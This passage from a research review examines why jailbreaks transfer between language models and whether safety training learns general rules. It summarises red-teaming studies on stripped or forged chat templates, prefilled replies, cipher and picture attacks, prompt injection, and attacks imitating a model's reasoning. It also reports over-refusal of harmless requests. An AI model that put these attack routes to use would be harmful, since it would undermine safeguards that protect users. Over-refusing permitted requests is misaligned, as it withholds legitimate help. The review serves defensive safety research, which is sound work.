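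The lower rates on the three closed models are hard to interpret because their rates for the starting prompts are missing and filters may have blocked some of the inputs.

### Readable, structural and optimised inputs

Readable jailbreaks are likely to transfer better than optimised strings because they work through their meaning, and models learn the meanings of words from much the same text. That meaning stays the same even when another model's tokenizer splits the words differently. An optimised string may depend on exact tokens, and nothing in the search that produced it prevents it from relying on quirks of the source model.

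Format exploits probably vary more in how well they transfer. Removing the chat format or starting the assistant's reply relies on behaviour that nearly all chat models share, but a forged marker can depend on exact characters, like an optimised string.

*Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) directly compared readable jailbreaks, which one language model wrote for another, with GCG's optimised strings, and reported that the readable ones generally transferred better. The comparison didn't include format exploits, and the models it used are now old.

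In Wu and colleagues' experiments, both searches produced text that worked better than the readable starting prompts on all six open targets, which is a reason not to dismiss optimised inputs. But that text kept much of the original wording, so the results don't show how well a meaningless string would transfer by itself.

No published study seems to have compared readable, structural and optimised exploits on the same targets. A fair test would choose exploits of each kind that succeed equally often on one source model, then try them on retrained copies of that model and on other companies' models. If structural exploits depend on what every chat model learns, their success rate should vary less between the retrained copies than the success rate of optimised exploits.

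## Does safety training teach a general rule or familiar patterns?

Safety training seems to teach something between a general rule and a set of familiar patterns. A model trained to refuse harmful requests in one chat format usually refuses more of them in other formats too, but less reliably. Part of what carries over is cruder than a rule about harm, such as refusing any request that contains alarming words.

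Retraining a model gives better evidence on this question than transfer between models, which can't settle it because several explanations predict transfer. If researchers train a model to resist one exploit and it learns a general rule, it should also resist exploits it wasn't trained on.

### Four explanations of the same failures

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed two influential explanations of why jailbreaks work. One is mismatched generalisation: safety training covers fewer kinds of input than the model learned to understand in pretraining. To test this, the paper used 32 harmful requests, written both in plain text and in a computer encoding that represents data as letters and digits. GPT-4 answered 34% of the requests when both request and reply were encoded, compared with 3% in plain text. GPT-3.5 mostly couldn't read the encoding, and 91% of its replies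 were unclear, so the weakness appeared only in the model capable enough to understand the input.

Their other explanation is competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text and follow instructions as well as to refuse harmful requests, and an attacker can bring these goals into conflict. GPT-4 answered seven of the harmful requests (22%) when told to begin its reply with words of agreement, but only two (6%) when told to begin with a neutral greeting. Those counts are small, but another test gave a similar result. Telling the model to avoid the usual wording of a refusal led to harmful answers to 25% of the requests, while reversing those instructions led to none.

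Role confusion and shared representations, discussed earlier, are two further explanations. The four make different predictions:

| Explanation | Exploits should transfer to | Retraining on some exploits should |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow safety training | Models that understand the input but didn't meet it in safety training | Protect against those exploits and perhaps similar ones |
| Competing objectives | Most models that follow instructions, whatever their markers | Work only by making the model less willing to follow instructions or continue text |
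| Misread roles | Models that identify speakers by the same cues | Protect against new forgeries only if the model starts to rely on its real role tags |
| Shared representations | Models that encode requests in similar ways, even with different templates | Leave the weakness in place unless it changes how the model encodes requests |

Different exploits may have different explanations. Narrow safety training could explain why removing the chat format works, because the model has rarely had to refuse requests without that format. Competing objectives are a better explanation for exploits that write the start of the model's reply, because even a base model with no safety training tends to continue the text it is given.

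### Why transfer can't decide between them

A harmful request without chat markers could work on two unrelated models whether they learned a surface pattern or a general concept. Both may have learned from similar training data to refuse when the text ends with an assistant's role tag. Or both may have learned that they shouldn't help a person who asks for something harmful, but not treat a bare line of text as a person asking.

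Angell and colleagues found that similar models share more jailbreaks. This finding is consistent with safety training teaching either a general rule or familiar patterns, because two models can have similar representations of a concept or of a surface pattern.

A developer could train one of the models to refuse bare requests, then test it in a third format that was absent from all its safety training. If the model learned a pattern, this training only adds another, and the model may still fail in the third format. It should do better there too if it learned the concept and the training taught it to recognise unusual text as a request.

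The test also needs harmless requests in the third format. Otherwise a model that refuses everything unfamiliar would look as if it had learned a general rule.

### Same meaning, different structure

A general rule about harm should give the same result for any two requests with the same meaning. *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem* (Broomfield, Gibbs and colleagues, 2025) bases a definition of safety on this idea, using pairs of inputs that have the same meaning but different structures, such as a single message and the same text split over several turns. A model is safe for that kind of pairing if a safe response to one input guarantees a safe response to the other.

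Researchers prepared six versions of each of 4,136 harmful instructions. Each version asked for the answer in a cipher, Welsh or Tamil, and was sent either in one message or over several. Averaged over the models, the attacks succeeded 21.0% of the time in one message and 24.1% over several.

The difference was larger on some models. Of the attacks that worked on Claude 3 Opus, 41.7% worked only over several turns and 8.3% only in one message. A model's replies vary, so some attacks would work in only one format by chance, but these should split about evenly between the two formats.

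Broomfield and colleagues also wrote 500 harmful requests as plain text and as pictures of text. The table shows the attack success rate for the English versions.

| Model | Plain text | One picture | Several pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 1% | 10% | 27% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1% | 0% | 25% |
| GPT-4o | 10% | 13% | 37% |
| GPT-4o mini | 9% | 3% | 2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 3% | 72% | 30% |
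| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2% | 23% | 26% |

Splitting the request over several pictures instead of one raised the success rate on four of the six models. But one picture worked best on Gemini 1.5 Flash, and plain text worked best on GPT-4o mini. Models can therefore share a general weakness to unusual structures even when the most effective structure differs between them.

A low attack success rate isn't always evidence of safety, because the judge gives the same score to a refusal and to a reply from a model that couldn't read the request. The models understood only about 3% of the instructions in pictures of Welsh or Tamil text. The attacks were chosen because they work on several models, so the study can't show how common such shared weaknesses are.

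The defence that Broomfield and colleagues built gives better evidence about the cause. It asks the model to rewrite an input as a plain English instruction, then checks whether the model would refuse that version. On the two kinds of picture attack that worked best against GPT-4o, the defence cut the success rate from 44% to 6%, while refusals of harmless inputs rose from 13% to 17%. GPT-4o did the rewriting itself, so it must have understood most of the requests and already learned to refuse them in plain English. It often didn't apply that training when the structure changed, which is what we would expect if its safety training was narrow.

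#### Newer models and unfamiliar writing

These models date from 2023 and 2024, but more recent ones show a similar gap. In *LLM Alignment–Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations*, Li, Sovrano and colleagues (2026) rewrote text using a simple reversible rule that preserves its meaning. They taught models to read and write the new form, then tested the models' abilities and refusals in it.

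Gemini 3 Flash learned the form from examples in its prompt. Its rate of harmful answers rose from 2.3% to 43.0%, while its scores on three tests of knowledge, science and arithmetic changed by at most 7.3 points. Claude 4 Sonnet's rate of harmful answers rose from 0% to 12.0%. Neither model's weights changed, so the experiment can't have damaged their safety training.

After GPT-4.1 mini learned the new form through fine-tuning, its rate was 13.3% in ordinary text and 74.3% in the new form. This result is harder to interpret because the fine-tuning data included some harmful examples in the new form, although Li, Sovrano and colleagues report that the gap can also appear after training on only harmless examples.

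Each rate comes from only 100 requests, but the models' abilities carried over to the new form better than their refusals did. The refusals may have carried over in part, since Gemini gave no harmful answer to 57% of the requests. However, it may have failed to understand some of those requests.

### Training on the exploits themselves

Early evidence suggested that developers can train away one kind of attack and leave others working. Wei and colleagues found that Claude v1.3 refused every jailbreak based on role play, apparently because Anthropic had trained it to. It even refused a harmless request framed as role play. Yet for each of the 32 harmful requests, at least one of their other attacks worked.

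Jiang and colleagues ran a more direct experiment on format exploits. They retrained Vicuna, on average the most vulnerable model in their tests, to give a fixed refusal to harmful requests with an altered chat format or with the reply already started. They then tested it on requests it hadn't seen. The table shows the share of these requests that received harmful answers, as judged by the moderator model, after 5 and 20 passes through the training data.

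| Input | Before | 5 passes | 20 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native format | 3.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| No format | 40.4% | 2.6% | 0.0% |
| ChatML | 37.9% | 33.3% | 0.0% |
| Reply started with a fixed phrase | 89.4% | 23.1% | 1.9% |
| Reply started with a phrase written for the request | 88.5% | 30.8% | 6.4% |

After five passes through the training data, Vicuna refused nearly every request without a format but still answered a third of those in ChatML. Jiang and colleagues don't specify which altered formats the training data contained. If ChatML was among them, the model learned to refuse in one altered format much faster than in another. If it wasn't, the model needed far more training before it also refused requests in a format it hadn't been trained on. Either way, the early learning was specific to a format.

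A follow-up experiment that mixed ordinary harmless requests into the training data gives stronger evidence. After five training passes over one mixture, the rate of harmful answers fell to zero for prompts without a chat format but rose to 79.5% for prompts in ChatML, about twice the original rate.

Twenty passes of the original training protected the model against everything in the table. But the experiment tested new requests only in formats the model had seen in training, so it can't show whether the model had learned a general rule or a list of formats. It also didn't measure whether the model would still answer harmless requests in those formats. Training that always pairs an unusual format with a refusal could teach a model to refuse anything in an unusual format.

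The training lowered Vicuna's score on MT-Bench, a test of how helpful a model is in conversation, from 6.28 to 6.02. Jiang and colleagues compare this to a drop from around the level of Llama-2's 70-billion-parameter chat model to below that of its 7-billion-parameter one. Such a drop would be expected if safety and helpfulness were competing objectives, but the other training mixtures don't show a steady trade-off. One raised the score to 6.36 but left a third of the ChatML requests unprotected. Another lowered it to 5.26, and the model still gave harmful answers to at least half the requests when the reply had been started for it. The effect on helpfulness seems to depend heavily on the choice of training data.

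### Training in one format and testing in another

Two studies from 2026 come closer to testing models on unseen formats. Liu and colleagues gave three reasoning models ordinary safety training, training some copies to imitate example responses and others by reinforcement learning. The training apparently always used the chat template, and they tested the models with and without it. The first two columns of figures below are averages calculated from their results on three sets of harmful requests. The last column shows the share of harmless but sensitive-sounding requests that the models refused.

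| Model and safety training | Safe responses, with template | Safe responses, no template | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, none added | 46.4% | 45.2% | 1.7% |
| Examples | 90.2% | 77.4% | 48.7% |
| Reinforcement learning | 99.9% | 93.4% | 74.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, none added | 60.9% | 62.2% | 3.0% |
| Examples | 95.4% | 87.8% | 45.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 99.5% | 87.9% | 42.3% |
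| Qwen3-4B, none added | 70.8% | 57.0% | 12.3% |
| Examples | 94.8% | 79.0% | 43.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 99.6% | 86.1% | 34.0% |

Liu and colleagues emphasise the gap between the first two columns, which ordinary safety training created in both DeepSeek models. But most of the protection carried over. If $s$ is the share of safe responses, the share of the improvement that carried over is

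$$\text{carry-over} = \frac{s_{\text{after, no template}} - s_{\text{before, no template}}}{s_{\text{after, template}} - s_{\text{before, template}}}$$

For the 7B model trained on examples, this ratio is 32.2 divided by 43.8, or 73%. Across all six cases it ranges from 66% to 101%. The highest values are probably inflated, because a model that already responds safely to nearly every request with the template has little room to improve.

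This is some of the best evidence that safety training carries over to formats it didn't use. But the model may score well partly because it refuses too much. As the last column shows, the 7B model refused 74.3% of the harmless requests after reinforcement learning. A model that refuses whenever it sees an alarming word will do so with or without a template, so it can score well in a new format without having learned what makes a request harmful.

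Guo and colleagues tested the reverse problem. They trained Llama-2-7B to give harmful answers in its native format, then tried to repair it. Before the repair, the retrained model answered 62.1% of harmful requests. The table shows how often it answered them in the native format after repair, for each format used in the repair.

| Examples used in the repair | Repaired in the native format | Repaired in a minimal format |
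|---|---|---|
| 512 | 17.6% | 41.6% |
| 1,500 | 2.4% | 35.6% |
| 6,500 | 1.8% | 26.0% |

With the most data, repair in the minimal format produced about 60% as much improvement as repair in the native format. Guo and colleagues stress that more data never made the two equal, which is evidence against a fully general rule. But much of the repair did carry over, even in a difficult case where the model had learned the harmful behaviour in the same format used for the test.

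When the model was instead damaged in the minimal format, it gave harmful answers 26.6% of the time in the native format. Repairing it in the minimal format lowered that rate to 2.4%, close to the original model's 1.7%, so both the damage and the repair had spread between formats.

They also warn that users can undo a repair by switching formats. After repair in the native format, the model still answered 19.7% of harmful requests in the minimal format. But the undamaged model answered 18.6%, so their repair had restored almost all of the original protection in that format. Four other repair methods did worse, leaving rates of 22.3% to 42.3%.

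*Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* (2024) found that a model's safety after further training also depends on the templates used in both training and testing. Budathoki and colleagues found that further training on harmless instructions eroded Llama's safety faster with the chat template than without it.

No study seems to have kept an entire chat template out of a model's safety training and then tested the model on both harmful and harmless requests in that template. The minimal format and the missing template are simpler than a foreign template, and a model may respond to them differently than it would to a foreign one.

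### Separating refusal from the template

If models rely too heavily on the tokens between the request and the reply, developers could try to make refusal depend on the request instead. Leong and colleagues, who diagnosed the problem, report that detaching safety mechanisms from these tokens is a promising way to reduce vulnerability to jailbreaks. They don't present it as a test of whether refusals extend to new formats.

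Liu and colleagues tried something similar through training. For each harmful request, they ran the model once normally and once with its attention to the template tokens blocked, and trained it to give the same safe response both times. They also found which words in harmful requests most affected the model's refusals, and had GPT-4o write harmless requests containing those words. The model learned to answer these normally.

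With reinforcement learning, the average gap between responses with and without the template fell from 6.5 to 3.6 points on the 7B model, from 11.7 to 3.7 on the 14B model and from 13.5 to 5.4 on Qwen3-4B. Refusals of harmless requests fell by 45% to 58%.

Removing each part of the method in turn showed that the two parts fixed different problems. Without the blocked-template training, the 7B model's gap was 12.9 points. Without the harmless requests, the gap was only 2.6 points, but the model refused 70.0% of harmless requests. So the original model had learned at least two shortcuts, one based on the template and one on words.

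This is good evidence that developers can reduce a model's reliance on its template. It's weaker evidence that the model learned a general rule, because blocking attention to the template in training is very similar to removing it in the test. Liu and colleagues also tried three jailbreak methods that weren't part of the training. The 7B model resisted 97.7% of these attacks on average, compared with 92.7% after ordinary reinforcement learning. They conclude that the model judges whether a request is harmful. But their models still refused 41% to 47% of the hardest set of harmless requests, so the models were still reacting to surface features.

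### Teaching models which role to obey

To resist prompt injection, a model needs a different rule, which is to obey the user and treat text from a web page as information. In 2024, Wallace and colleagues proposed training models to follow an explicit order of priority among roles. This training may teach a model to track where text came from, or only to recognise attacks.

If a web page contains a command to upload a private file, a model could ignore the command because it came from a web page, which Ye and colleagues call role perception, or because it looks like a known attack, which they call attack memorisation. Only role perception should protect against new kinds of attack.

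They argue that today's models rely on memorisation, and point out that human testers often reach success rates near 100% on models with almost perfect benchmark scores. This shows that the models' resistance is narrow, but it doesn't show that misreading roles is the cause, because a model could correctly identify the source of a command and still obey it.

Memorisation also has drawbacks, according to Ye and colleagues. A model that learns to treat text that sounds like reasoning as untrustworthy may start to treat its own reasoning the same way, and one that learns to treat file uploads as suspicious may refuse when the real user asks for one.

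The retraining experiments described earlier support their concern. Wang and colleagues' model seemed to resist unfamiliar attacks, but it had partly learned to recognise types of task and to trust whatever came first. Edelman and colleagues' model, trained only on imitations without markers, recognised about a third of the forgeries that used other styles of marker but none of those that used its own. Because the training included no markers, this tested whether the protection would extend to them, and it did so only partly.

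#### Marking roles inside the model

Developers could also change how the model receives the role. In an ordinary model, each token starts as a vector that depends on the token itself, and the role tag can affect it only later, through attention. Some newer designs build the role into every token's starting vector. In a simple version,

$$x_i = E(\text{token}_i) + R(\text{role}_i)$$

where $E$ gives the usual vector for the token and $R$ gives a vector for the role that the software has assigned to it. If a web page contains a forged user tag, the tokens of that tag and everything after it still carry the vector for tool output. The attacker controls the text but not $R$.

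If misread roles cause prompt injection, this design should protect against forgeries in every chat format, including ones absent from training. But the model could ignore the extra vector and keep relying on style, because style and role nearly always agree in ordinary training conversations. The training would therefore also have to include text whose style and role conflict.

Ye and colleagues list several such designs from 2025 but don't give results for them. They suggest using role probes to check whether a defence changes the perceived role or only makes the model memorise more known attacks. This would be a useful test of these designs, because a model could resist every forgery in a benchmark and still confuse roles as much as before.

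### The case for general learning

The best behavioural evidence for a general rule is that Llama-3 and Llama-2 still refused nearly every request in foreign formats. Their developer may have trained them on similar formats, but a comparison with Vicuna suggests that the kind of safety training matters. The Vicuna version that Jiang and colleagues tested has the same base model and vocabulary as Llama-2's chat model, yet in ChatML it gave harmful answers far more often than Llama-2 did. Pretraining and tokenization can't explain that difference, so it must come from post-training.

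Vicuna learned by imitating example conversations, whereas Meta also trained Llama-2 on people's preferences between responses. Meade and colleagues found a similar divide in resistance to optimised strings. Safety training may therefore generalise in some developers' models but not in others, which would also help explain why the same exploit works on one company's model and fails on another's.

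Evidence from inside models is less clear. Zhang and colleagues found a signal of harm at the assistant's header, but it could reflect either an understanding of harm or the words that harmful texts tend to contain. A stricter test would compare harmful and harmless passages with nearly the same wording. Liu and colleagues built harmless requests around alarming words, which would suit this test, but they used them to train models and not to study this signal.

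Newer models resist many more known attacks. Li and colleagues tested 32 open models with 56 jailbreak techniques and ranked both gpt-oss models and a Qwen reasoning model as the safest. They credit these models' ability to reason about a request before answering. Yet Ye and colleagues usually succeeded in attacking both gpt-oss models with text that imitated their reasoning. The ability to reason had made the models safer against familiar attacks, but it had also given attackers a new role to imitate.
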